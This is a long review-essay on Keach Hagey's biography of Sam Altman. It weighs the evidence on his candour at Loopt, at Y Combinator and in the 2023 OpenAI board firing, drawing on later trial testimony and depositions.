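# Keach Hagey's The Optimist and Its Assessment of Sam Altman

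## How the book was written and what Altman contributed

Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* is the first biography of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Hagey covers media and technology for the Wall Street Journal. W. W. Norton published the book on 20 May 2025, the same day that Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a harsher account of OpenAI, came out.

Altman grew up in St. Louis and dropped out of Stanford to build Loopt, a phone app that showed people where their friends were. He later ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young start-ups and coaches their founders, and in 2015 he started OpenAI with Elon Musk and others. ChatGPT made him famous at the end of 2022. A year later OpenAI's board fired him, and most of the current arguments about him go back to that week.

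### OpenAI and its board in 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory. Its stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Building such systems turned out to cost far more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit and took money from outside investors, of whom Microsoft became the largest. The investors got a capped share of any future profits, but the nonprofit's directors kept control. The directors owed their duty to the mission and could dismiss the chief executive. Altman had none of the special voting shares that protect many Silicon Valley founders from their boards.

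Six people sat on OpenAI's board in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman, the president and board chair, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist at Georgetown University who had joined the board in 2021. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had no seat, but she matters to the story because she worked directly under Altman and had her own complaints about him.

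On 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors fired Altman on a video call. Staff threatened to leave in large numbers, and within a week he was back under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his seat (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI staff call the episode "the Blip".

### From a newspaper profile to a book

Hagey reported on the media business before she wrote about Altman. According to her biography on the website of Keen On America, a podcast where she discussed the book, she covered Viacom, Time Warner and 21st Century Fox for the Journal and led a team that won an award for its reporting on the power struggle inside Viacom. She later helped break the Facebook Files, the paper's series on Facebook's internal documents. Her first book, *The King of Content*, was a biography of Sumner Redstone, who controlled Viacom and CBS.

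Hagey's earlier work on Redstone was good preparation for a book whose central event is a boardroom coup, although on paper the two men are nearly opposites, since Redstone had the votes and Altman did not. That background also helps explain why *The Optimist* is about deals, money and who can fire whom, rather than how a language model works. Altman himself is not a coder, and Hagey calls him a promoter, according to Kirkus Reviews.

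The book grew out of "The Contradictions of Sam Altman, AI Crusader", a profile that Hagey wrote with her Journal colleague Berber Jin in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. In his Washington Free Beacon review, *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, Ian Haworth called the book impeccably detailed and said it went well beyond the profile, but he thought it still felt like an extension of it.

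The extra detail comes from Hagey's interviews, which numbered more than 250 according to the publisher's description (Norton's British arm says more than 200). She talked to Altman's relatives, friends, teachers, mentors and colleagues, and to investors in his companies, and she spent hours with Altman himself. Hao also interviewed over 250 people, by the count in her 2026 interview with The Nerve, but unlike Hao, Hagey had access to Altman and his family. She also talked to Peter Thiel, the investor who mentored Altman, who told her that people should treat Altman as "more of a messiah figure".

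The story runs from Chicago in the early 1980s, before Altman's birth, to around the end of 2024. Hagey finished the book before several of the people named above had to testify about the firing under oath in 2025 and 2026. She relied instead on what people chose to tell her and the documents they let her see. Her account of the firing, which the Journal excerpted before publication, draws on insiders, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt.

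### How Altman came to take part

Hagey told the technology news site TechCrunch that Altman was unhappy about the book and that she set out expecting to produce a write-around, a profile based on interviews with other people because the subject refuses to cooperate. That was workable because Altman has so many former colleagues, business partners and enemies, and it probably helped her in the end, since the book was going to exist whether he took part or not. After a long negotiation, he sat for several long interviews. He has also said that he will never read the book.

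According to *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey*, a chapter-by-chapter summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, Hagey describes two of her meetings with Altman in the prologue. The first was at OpenAI's unmarked headquarters in San Francisco, during the early frenzy over ChatGPT. The timing suggests it was an interview for the newspaper profile. If so, Altman gave her some of the book's material before there was a book for him to object to. The second meeting was in New York after his firing, and Hagey found him more guarded.

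Altman did not publicly acknowledge his participation until shortly before Hagey's and Hao's books appeared, when he wrote on X that several books about OpenAI and himself were on the way and that "we only participated in two". These were Hagey's and a forthcoming book by the technology journalist Ashlee Vance. He warned that any book would contain mistakes, especially with some people "so intent on twisting things", but he gave Hagey and Vance credit for trying to get it right. The post is quoted, with a cut in the middle, in Creative Collaboration's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025), a repost of an interview that Hao gave to Mashable. That interview is dated 19 May 2025, so Altman wrote the post no later than that day. Hao also told Big Think that he posted it right before publication.

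This is thin praise for a biographer. Altman vouched for Hagey's effort but left himself free to dispute anything she had written. His remark about people "intent on twisting things" plainly referred to Hao, whom he did not name, and he seems to have written the post about her book rather than Hagey's.

### His two objections

Altman told Hagey directly why he objected to the biography, and she included his reasons in the book. He disliked "the warping of history" that follows when one person comes to stand for a company or a whole technological revolution, and called it "unfair to the exceptional work of other people". He was also superstitious about celebrating too soon and thought a biography now was "a decade or two premature".

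Altman's first objection, that he was just one contributor among many, has some merit. He did not invent the methods behind ChatGPT, and a biography relates every event to its subject. But by the time he made the objection, it was hard to reconcile with how much the company's survival had depended on him. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had threatened to walk out unless he came back. According to Doria's summary of the prologue, Hagey similarly argues that his return, backed by employees and large corporate allies, showed how central he had become.

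In her other reply, given to TechCrunch, Hagey said she regards AI as a moral project. On that view, the moral formation of the man leading it is a fair subject for a biographer. OpenAI largely supports this premise by claiming to act on behalf of humanity and asking governments and the public to believe it. A company that makes accounting software makes no such claim, so the public has little need to know what its chief executive learned at home about right and wrong.

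This also answers most of the objection about timing. If Altman is making decisions now that affect a great many people, a portrait in 2045 will come too late to help them. Haworth sided with Altman on timing and found it "simply too soon" for Hagey's larger pronouncements, such as her line that everyone has stepped into a science fiction story of Altman's making. He has a point about sentences like that one, but his complaint doesn't apply to the parts of the book that record what Altman did and whom he told about it. It is better to write those parts early, while the witnesses are alive and still remember.

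### The father's housing deals

Hagey traces Altman's moral formation mainly to his father, Jerry, who arranged financing for affordable housing. She opens her first chapter in 1983 at the inauguration of Harold Washington, Chicago's first Black mayor, whom Jerry had worked to elect. Jerry had grown up comfortably in St. Louis, where segregation determined which neighbourhoods got investment, and had studied economics at the Wharton School. He then went into city government in Hartford, where he experimented with nonprofit ventures and unusual uses of public funds. Later, he worked with the insurer Aetna and other institutions to put together funding for low-income housing in run-down parts of Brooklyn and in former steel communities.

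Pedro Doria's wiki portrays Jerry Altman as admiring the community organisers around him, but with a different talent from theirs, for putting a moral cause in terms that bankers, corporations and city officials could accept. It also describes him as confident that a project which looked impossible would work once it had the right partners and financing.

Hagey uses this history to explain the son's faith in progress and his liking for partnerships between government and private capital. The resemblance is real. OpenAI in 2023 was a public purpose with investors' money underneath it, which is roughly what Jerry spent his career assembling on a smaller scale. And it is a more specific explanation than the usual one for technology founders, the early encounter with a computer. (Hagey has that too. Haworth lists it among the clichés of the genre, along with parents who instil determination.)

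Still, Hagey went looking for this resemblance when she already knew how the story turned out, and plenty of founders without a housing financier in the family talk about progress exactly as Altman does. The bigger difficulty is that a childhood among idealistic dealmakers may explain why he believes AI will make everyone richer, but it explains very little about why four directors stopped believing him. When the board fired Altman, its complaint was that he had not been "consistently candid", not that he was too optimistic.

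### Is it an authorised biography?

The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* described Hagey's book as "what could be called the authorised version" because she had access to Altman and many of the main characters, including his family and friends. The reviewer thought Hao's account had "more bite" because OpenAI had kept her at arm's length.

Calling the book authorised is about half right. An authorised biographer normally starts with the subject's blessing, and often gives the subject some say over the text in return for papers and introductions. Altman, however, was displeased when Hagey began. Nothing suggests that he had any control over what she wrote, and he would be unlikely to announce that he was never going to read the book if he had the right to approve it. The content also suggests that she wrote independently. Transformer's *Book Review*,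 which covers Hagey and Hao together, finds in the two books a leader with "a concerning habit of dishonesty, deception, and manipulation". The Economist itself added that *The Optimist* is "no hagiography". Tim Wu's description in the New York Times, "written with Altman's cooperation", is more accurate than "authorised".

Other subjects have cooperated with a biographer without controlling the book, and some have later turned against it. Joe Hagan refused to write an "authorized" life of Jann Wenner, the founder of Rolling Stone, and insisted on a free hand, which he got along with hundreds of interviews. Wenner turned against the book when he saw how Hagan had used them. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that in 2017, as publication approached, Wenner withdrew an invitation for Hagan to appear with him on stage. Altman decided not to read *The Optimist*, which spares him a similar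 reaction to its contents.

Access clearly gave Hagey material that a book written without Altman's cooperation would have lacked, most obviously the family history. It also let her observe Altman in person, which was better than relying on former colleagues' recollections. His effect on people in a room is a large part of how he raised the money, and she writes that he looks at you "as though he is speaking to the most important person in the world". By Doria's account, he also briefly dropped the talk of benefiting humanity during the San Francisco interview and started disparaging OpenAI's competitors.

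The drawbacks of access are harder to see from outside. A reporter negotiating for interviews has a reason to be careful about whom else she calls. Hao has said she held off contacting OpenAI's staff for that reason during almost six months of talks, after which the company turned her down anyway. There is no sign that Hagey softened her account to keep her interviews, and she had so many other sources that she could have managed without them. But unlike Hao, she had spent hours with Altman, who is charming, and readers should keep that in mind when comparing the two writers' judgments of him.

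Altman seems to have revealed less in those hours than one might hope. When Hagey asked him how turning OpenAI into a profit-making company fitted with its original aim of avoiding an AI arms race, he mostly equivocated, according to Publishers Weekly's *The Optimist*. In *On Sam Altman*, the mathematician Haggstrom (2025) called the book a disappointment because it gave him no insight into Altman's inner world. Hagey may be partly responsible for that, but a good deal of it is surely due to Altman, who had been giving interviews for most of his adult life and knew how to get through several long ones without telling her much that he did not want in print.

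## Loopt and Y Combinator, 2005 to 2019

Altman was 19 and still at Stanford when he started pitching Loopt, his app for finding friends on a map, in 2005. The main obstacle before the iPhone was the mobile carriers, which held the location data and decided what programs ran on their customers' phones. Because the app would be of little use if half of a user's friends were on a network it didn't cover, Altman had to get permission from nearly every carrier in the country.

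Altman was good at winning support for Loopt. The company got early money from Y Combinator and an investment from Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known venture firms in Silicon Valley, and the carriers signed up. In The Next Web's *Loopt CEO Sam Altman sees new advertising possibilities for location* (2010), he said Loopt had aimed to cover as many devices as possible, and that it now worked on all the US carriers and had more than 3 million users. He also got a meeting with Steve Jobs and a place for Loopt in the launch of Apple's App Store, according to Audioboom's *SILICON VALLEY KINGMAKER*, a summary of an interview with Hagey.

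### Privacy

Loopt's app showed where people were, which made it useful to stalkers. Hagey writes that Altman dealt with the privacy worries by "running straight at" them. In the passages that Transformer quotes, he "seemed to relish talking about them to anyone who would listen", and he used them to present Loopt as the careful company in its field, with strict safeguards against misuse. He made the same case to lawmakers in Washington, encouraging them to set rules for the industry early and offering Loopt's help in working them out.

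Transformer rightly finds the similarity to OpenAI's lobbying striking. In May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT came out, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that AI could do great harm and suggested that the government license the most powerful models. He again raised the danger himself and offered to help with the rules.

The resemblance doesn't show that he was insincere on either occasion. The risk from location apps was real, and a founder who worried about it would have said much the same things. Loopt also had a commercial reason to say them, since no carrier wanted to approve an app that a stalker then used against one of its customers. A better test of sincerity is how a company behaves when lawmakers propose a rule that would hurt its business. Loopt never faced that test, because Congress passed no general law on location data while the company existed. OpenAI did, and by May 2025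 Altman was warning another Senate committee against requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model. He may have honestly changed his mind, but lawmakers would be wise to discount his offers of help until there is a specific bill to consider.

### The staff revolts

Altman was much less popular inside Loopt than with carriers and investors. Senior staff twice tried to get the board to replace him. First "much of the senior management" complained to the directors that he "sometimes said things that weren't true", in Hagey's words. Later "a dozen of the company's senior leaders" asked for a new chief executive. Loopt had fewer than 60 employees at the end of 2011, so a dozen was probably most of the people who ran it.

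The Economist gives a slightly different grievance from Hagey's book, that Altman pursued his own ideas without telling his colleagues. According to Gizmodo, a New Yorker investigation of Altman in April 2026 also found that senior employees had asked the board to fire him over a lack of transparency. This is decent corroboration that the revolts happened, although the same former employees may have talked to both sets of reporters.

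The board kept him each time because his financial backers stayed loyal. Their loyalty was understandable, since Altman had raised the money and won over the carriers, and the staff wanted him removed for a fault that had not yet cost the investors anything. Mark Jacobstein, Loopt's former chief operating officer, defended him to the Wall Street Journal in 2023. When Altman imagines something, Jacobstein said, "it sort of becomes true in his head". He considered this an extraordinary trait in an ambitious entrepreneur, but granted that it might lead one to stretch and could make people uncomfortable. Investors can tolerate that trait more easily than employees can, because they hold many companies and need only a few to succeed.

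Altman was also useful to Sequoia outside Loopt. The Journal reported that he had helped the firm invest early in Stripe, the payments company, which became one of its most lucrative deals. The investors judging the complaints therefore had more than Loopt's performance to consider, though this doesn't prove that Sequoia protected him in return.

One accusation is more serious than the rest and much less well supported. According to the Publishers Weekly review, Hagey reports that Altman nearly lost his job over allegations that he had helped former colleagues illegally reverse-engineer a competitor's code in 2009. Reverse-engineering a program, or taking it apart to find out how it works, is often legal in the United States, so it would be illegal only if some further fact made it so, such as a broken licence agreement. The review names neither the competitor nor the colleagues, and Transformer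 and The Economist both describe the revolts without mentioning the accusation. Until someone produces a document or a named witness, it should be treated as an allegation by Hagey's sources, and the case against Altman shouldn't rest on it.

### The sale

In March 2012 Green Dot, which sells prepaid debit cards, bought Loopt for about $43 million. Sequoia had invested in both companies and helped arrange the deal, according to the Journal. Publishers Weekly describes Loopt as "sold for parts", and Green Dot had no obvious use for an app that mapped where people's friends were.

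The number of people using Loopt by then is still disputed. NDTV puts its registered users at five million, but that counts everyone who had ever signed up. Reuters reported at the time of the sale that only 500 people used the app a day. Altman replied that this was off by orders of magnitude and that he would post data to prove it. Lenz, an automated fact-checking site, found no sign that he did, although an automated search failing to find an old web post is weak evidence. Some accounts say he claimed 100 times as many users as Reuters had reported. That would be 50,000 people a day, or 1% of registered users, so the app had failed even by his own figures.

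The question came up again 14 years later. Elon Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission, and at the trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026 his lawyers attacked Altman's honesty. They used testimony from former OpenAI colleagues and criticism from his earlier career, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, the Loopt accusation was that he had lied about the daily user count. Altman tried to avoid such questions by asking the lawyer to cite specific testimony and saying that he was unaware of some of the allegations. He denied ever lying to advance his business interests. As chief executive, Altman surely once knew how many people used Loopt, and the true number would have helped him if it was close to what he had claimed.

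### Why Graham and Livingston chose him

Y Combinator takes in start-ups in groups. It invests a small amount in each in return for a stake of several per cent, coaches the founders for about three months and then has them present to a room of investors. Most of the companies never become worth much, and the firm makes its money on a few, such as Airbnb and Stripe. Its president sees many young companies before other investors do and can make introductions for all of them.

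Paul Graham and Jessica Livingston, who are married, were among Y Combinator's founders, and Loopt had been in their first group of companies. They made Altman president in 2014, when he was 28. His only company had recently sold for a modest price after two revolts by its managers, but Graham had formed his opinion of Altman long before the sale. In 2008 he wrote that you could parachute Altman onto an island of cannibals, "come back in 5 years and he'd be the king" (The Ringer, 2026). Graham meant this as praise, because he was looking for founders whom nothing could stop, and Altman had won over the phone companies as a student. According to Audioboom's summary of Hagey, Altman had also learned at Loopt that his real talent was for investing and spotting trends, which suits running Y Combinator better than running an app company. Altman wanted the job, too. A founder who had been through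 Y Combinator told Karen Hao that the only time Altman ever smiled uncontrollably was when Graham asked him to take over.

### OpenAI on the side

Altman started OpenAI at the end of 2015 and continued to run Y Combinator. Hagey reports that Livingston was "surprised and hurt" when she found out how much of his time OpenAI was taking. She reportedly did not speak to him for years afterwards.

Altman used Y Combinator's assets, as well as his working hours, for OpenAI. OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to offer, while the researchers it wanted could get valuable stock at Google or Facebook, so he used Y Combinator equity to help recruit people. This was clever and may have helped OpenAI in its early days. But the equity represented years of work by Y Combinator's partners, and OpenAI was Altman's project. Some of them thought he might have a conflict of interest, or that this was at the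 very least an "unseemly leveraging of the YC brand", in Hagey's words. The Economist, drawing on her account, adds that the board meant to oversee him did not function, so the partners had nowhere obvious to complain except to Graham and Livingston.

The Journal reported another grievance in 2023. Altman had barred the partners from running outside investment funds, yet he kept his own.

The overlap between Y Combinator and OpenAI caused Altman trouble again at the 2026 trial. He had told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but in court he admitted to an indirect stake through Y Combinator's investment in the company, Tech Brew reported. Such a stake is easy to forget, though less so for a former president of Y Combinator. Musk's lawyer suggested that Altman had misled the senators, while Altman's lawyers complained of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

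### Did Y Combinator fire him?

For years, almost nobody outside Y Combinator asked why Altman had left. The usual explanation was that he had gone to work on OpenAI full time. Then OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, and within days reports emerged that Y Combinator had also fired him in 2019. Al-Sibai's *It Is Happening Again* contrasted the video call that ended his job at OpenAI with the earlier dismissal, for which his boss had traveled internationally to see him in person.

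The Economist, drawing on Hagey and Hao, writes that Livingston fired Altman. Altman has always denied this, in public and in recent depositions, and Graham denies it too. In a 2024 statement, Graham wrote that when OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive, Livingston told Altman that if he was going to work there full time, they should find someone else to run Y Combinator, and Altman agreed. Graham added that he and Livingston would have been just as happy if Altman had found someone else to run OpenAI.

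Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz told a different story in the New Yorker in April 2026, based on interviews with several Y Combinator founders and partners and on documents from the period. By 2018, they wrote, several partners were so frustrated with Altman that they complained to Graham. He and Livingston apparently had a frank talk with Altman, and afterwards Graham told people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting. Altman told the magazine that he did not resist. They reported that Graham had been clear in private that Altman's departure was due to the partners' mistrust, and that he once told colleagues "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) quotes the passage in full, along with Graham's replies.

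Graham replied on X that the account was false and that reading false accounts of his own actions annoyed him. He said the remark about lying came from a conversation after Altman had resigned, when a partner told Graham that he and some others had been unhappy under Altman. Graham answered that Altman had always said the partners were happy, so Altman was either out of touch or lying. Graham added that Altman's successor had given the same assurance and was also wrong.

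This explanation is plausible and makes the quotation much less damning, but the two accounts still conflict on when Graham learned that the partners were unhappy. The New Yorker reports that they took their complaints to him before Altman left, while Graham says he heard about their unhappiness after the resignation. The 2024 statement also starts the story with the for-profit subsidiary, which OpenAI announced in March 2019, months after the complaints that Farrow and Marantz describe. Emails from the time could settle this. Graham's account is strengthened by the fact that he was there and the magazine's sources are mostly anonymous. But he chose Altman for the job, and he has reason to prefer a version in which that choice did not go badly wrong.

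Part of the dispute is only over the word "fired". Graham told the New Yorker that he and Livingston had no legal power to fire anyone and could only "apply moral pressure". He could have said this whether he wanted Altman out or wanted him to choose between his two jobs. Most likely Livingston gave Altman an ultimatum, and everyone involved could guess which job he would keep. People outside the technology industry would probably call that being pushed out.

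The evidence about the chairmanship is firmer, because much of it was on a public website. Altman told some partners he would step down as president and become chairman. In May 2019 a post on Y Combinator's blog announced the new president, with a note that Altman was "transitioning to Chairman". A few months later the note read that he had "stepped away from any formal position", and later it disappeared. According to the Journal, Altman had published the announcement before the partnership agreed to it, and the partnership never did. A securities filing still listed him as chairman in 2021, though he says he learned of this only much later.

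### How far this is a pattern

At both Loopt and Y Combinator, people who worked closely with Altman said that he pursued his own projects without telling them and that they could not rely on what he told them. The complaints came years apart, from mostly different people who had no stake in the later fight over OpenAI. OpenAI's directors and executives made similar complaints in 2023.

This reporting calls for caution, though, because nearly all of it dates from after November 2023, when journalists were looking for precedents and their sources knew it. An employee who found Altman exasperating in 2009 may well remember him as dishonest now. The New Yorker found one much older warning, from Aaron Swartz, a programmer in the same first Y Combinator group who died in 2013. Swartz told friends that Altman could "never be trusted", but this too reached print through friends' memories, more than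 a decade later. Some of the alleged conduct is also common among founders and managers, such as exaggerating user numbers or telling bosses that the staff are happy. Graham said roughly this when the trial began, writing that Altman was no different in kind from other powerful people in Silicon Valley and that "I don't think he's less honest than Elon". But Graham has never simply said that Altman is honest, as Daring Fireball had already pointed out.

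The most sympathetic view of Altman in Hagey's book comes from another Y Combinator partner, who told her that he is moral and tries to do the right thing. The partner added that Altman is averse to conflict and not a great communicator, and that "sometimes he moves so quickly that he breaks trust". According to Farrow in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Altman now similarly attributes the complaints to a wish to please people and a dislike of conflict.

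This explains some of the episodes quite well. A man who hates confrontation would put off telling Livingston how much time he was giving to OpenAI, and would tell her that the partners were content. It explains the chairmanship less well, since announcing a title that his partners had not agreed to was likely to start a conflict. Whatever his motive, the people he dealt with could not plan around what he told them. Altman also claims that the habit hurt him mainly early in his career and that he has at least partly got over it. His time at Loopt and Y Combinator can't settle that, because it is the early career he is talking about.

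## The November 2023 firing and the evidence behind it

The board announced Altman's dismissal in a short blog post. The only reason it gave was that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) recounts a second statement, that Sunday, in which the directors said his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They gave no examples in either statement, and Fortune (2024) later wrote that this made Altman look like the victim of "a bunch of clumsy amateurs".

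Toner gave some examples in a May 2024 podcast interview, covered in Hetzner (2024), *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She said that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling the board in advance, and that the directors learned about it on Twitter. She also said Altman had not told them that he legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund. Soon after the firing, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi, had concluded that Altman tried to force out a director by lying to board members about what other members had said.

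So the outline was public before the Wall Street Journal ran an excerpt from Hagey's book on 28 March 2025. Hagey added the details and showed how heavily the board had relied on Murati. Mowshowitz lists the main details in *OpenAI #12*. Since then, Sutskever has answered questions about the excerpt under oath in a pretrial deposition, and jurors in Musk's lawsuit have heard from Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley.

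### Safety approvals

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board, which Sutskever and the lawyers call the DSB, that was meant to approve major model releases in advance. In three of Hagey's stories, Altman bypasses the board or misreports its decisions.

In the first, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Toner checked and found that it had approved only one. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Toner told the court the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If the process was that loose, Altman could have honestly lost track of what the board had approved. But he gave the directors, whose job was to supervise him, wrong information about two of the three enhancements, and the error was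 in his favour.

Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors about the breach. Mowshowitz writes that Altman "allowed" the test. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary, says only that Microsoft went ahead and Altman did not disclose it. This is a big difference, because in Mowshowitz's version Altman broke the rule himself rather than only keeping quiet about a partner that had. Neither the India test nor the three enhancements seems to have featured much in the trial coverage, so both still depend on Hagey's sources.

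The third story, about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, has more evidence to support it. Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said Turbo did not need to go through the joint safety board. Jason Kwon, the lawyer concerned, denied having said so. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati has since answered "no" under oath when lawyers asked her whether Altman was telling the truth about the legal advice.

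That is good evidence that Murati believed Altman had lied to her, but weaker evidence of what Kwon had told Altman, which only the two of them know first-hand. They may have had a confused conversation about a technical exemption. Mowshowitz, a critic of Altman, thinks skipping the review may have been reasonable and objects only to the false account of the lawyer's opinion.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired at $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits, took a stricter view. He told the jury that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing Turbo without a safety review and falsely saying that it needed none, even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). Schizer assumed the facts as Musk's side presented them, so his testimony is not evidence that they are true. But he is surely right about the board's duty, because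 OpenAI's directors had no engineers of their own to check what Altman told them.

### What Altman left out

Toner repeated her ChatGPT story at the trial, and said it had not surprised her because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, who was also a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the whole board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is hardly neutral. Still, this complaint is one of the best supported, because two directors testified to it under oath. It may also be one of the less damning, because OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect it to become so popular.

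Nobody disputes that Altman legally owned the Startup Fund. Hagey reports that he called the arrangement temporary and said it was for tax reasons, which may well be true, and he gave up control in April 2024. Legal ownership is also different from collecting the fund's profits. But Toner's complaint was that he had presented himself to the board as having no financial interest in the company, and directors can't judge a conflict of interest they don't know about. If the arrangement was innocent, he could easily have explained it to the board at the time.

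### Murati's complaints about management

Murati's grievances had little to do with safety. Brockman reported to her but went to Altman when they disagreed. After she raised this and other problems, Altman brought the head of human resources to his one-to-one meetings with her until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. Sutskever labelled the episode "Subtle Retaliation".

A list of criticisms that Murati wrote on 30 September 2022, over a year before the firing, supports part of this. She apparently gave it to Altman directly. Field quotes her complaint that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals" was producing chaos, and that Altman would tell her a team was failing while also telling her he didn't know what was going on. She asked him to bring his concerns to her rather than let her hear them from others. The list is stronger evidence than most of the testimony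 because nobody in 2022 was preparing for a lawsuit or talking to a biographer, but it describes disorganisation more than dishonesty.

Murati went further at the trial, where she said her worry was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Asked if he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she said "Not always".

Sutskever had the same experience. Hagey reports that Altman promised both him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, that they could set the direction of OpenAI's research. By her account, the company lost months of work as a result, and Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman. In his deposition, Sutskever confirmed that Altman had told the two men "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he perceived that as lying, but Sutskever's own lawyer cut the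 question off. The question was fair, because a manager who can't bear to disappoint either of two rivals may promise both the same job without planning to deceive anyone.

### The claim about McCauley

In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, a rival laboratory founded by former OpenAI staff. Altman wanted her off the board. According to Hagey, he told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave because of the article, but McCauley had not said this.

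If Hagey is right, Altman invented one director's opinion to turn another director against a third, and all three were among the six people who could decide whether he kept his job. Chaotic management or confusion over procedure can't explain this. It is the most serious item on the list, and Mowshowitz considers it enough on its own to justify firing him.

The sworn testimony supports part of this story but does not settle it. Sutskever testified that he had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and had "at least at one point" expressed support for it. He thought her article "not far from obviously inappropriate". So Altman did have a conversation of the kind Hagey describes, with someone who was already partly persuaded. But *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contains only some of the pages, and in those nobody asks him what Altman said about McCauley. McCauley told the court that lies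 were among the board's "buckets of concerns" about Altman, and that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The Mendocino Voice's report of her testimony does not include the remark that Altman reportedly attributed to her.

### The Sutskever memo

Toner testified that the firing began when Sutskever contacted her to share his worries about Altman. Sutskever then spoke to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. He responded with a 52-page memo. It opens with the charge that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying" and that he sets his executives against one another. Sutskever also sent a second memo criticising Brockman.

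Sutskever wanted the board to dismiss Altman. He sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks. He kept it from Altman because, he said, Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear".

Hagey wrote that Sutskever had been waiting until the balance of the board made it possible to replace Altman. Sutskever confirmed this in his deposition when OpenAI's lawyer read him the sentence. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it was not feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". The board had shrunk from nine members to six, and Mowshowitz thinks Altman blundered badly by not filling the empty seats with allies. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever told the jury he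 had spent about a year collecting evidence.

Sutskever also corrected Hagey's claim that he had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer when Altman was fired. He said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. He had not spoken to her for the article, so her account of his expectations must have come from somebody else. The correction is small, but it is a reason to be cautious about the other private thoughts she reports in her account of the firing.

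The deposition weakens the memo more than it weakens Hagey's account. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check what she told him. He never asked Kwon about the legal advice on Turbo, and he didn't know whether Turbo had gone through the joint safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. He also didn't speak to the head of human resources about the meetings with Murati, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, he replied, "It didn't occur to me."

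The memo also contains the claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever got this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, so the claim isn't independent support for the disputed story of Altman's departure from Y Combinator. Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several other employees, but he didn't know of the directors discussing this. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

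Some of the evidence did not come from Murati. Toner knew first-hand about the three enhancements, ChatGPT and the Startup Fund, and Sutskever was present for the conflicting promises about research. Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had advanced concerns that the board already held. But most of the individual stories have only one first-hand witness besides Altman, nearly always Toner, Murati or Sutskever. These three had also compared their accounts before the firing, so their agreement about his character is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

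Mowshowitz concludes that either the board had a duty to fire Altman or its members are lying about what happened. But they could also have honestly believed some things that were wrong, because nobody had checked. I don't think this clears Altman on the McCauley story or on what he kept from the board, but it does weaken the case that the directors had to defend to 770 angry employees.

### Why the firing collapsed

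The four directors signed the document dismissing Altman on 16 November and named Murati interim chief executive, counting on her support. But Hagey writes that they felt unable to explain the decision in public because so much of their information came from Murati and they wanted to protect her. Employees heard a vague accusation from the board, while Altman and Brockman reportedly phoned them to say there had been "an evil coup".

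Mowshowitz takes Hagey's article to mean that the board kept its reasons from Murati herself, and he points out that protecting her can't explain that. The text messages that came out at the trial complicate this account. Early on Monday 20 November, Murati told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you", so they had explained themselves to her by then, though perhaps too late.

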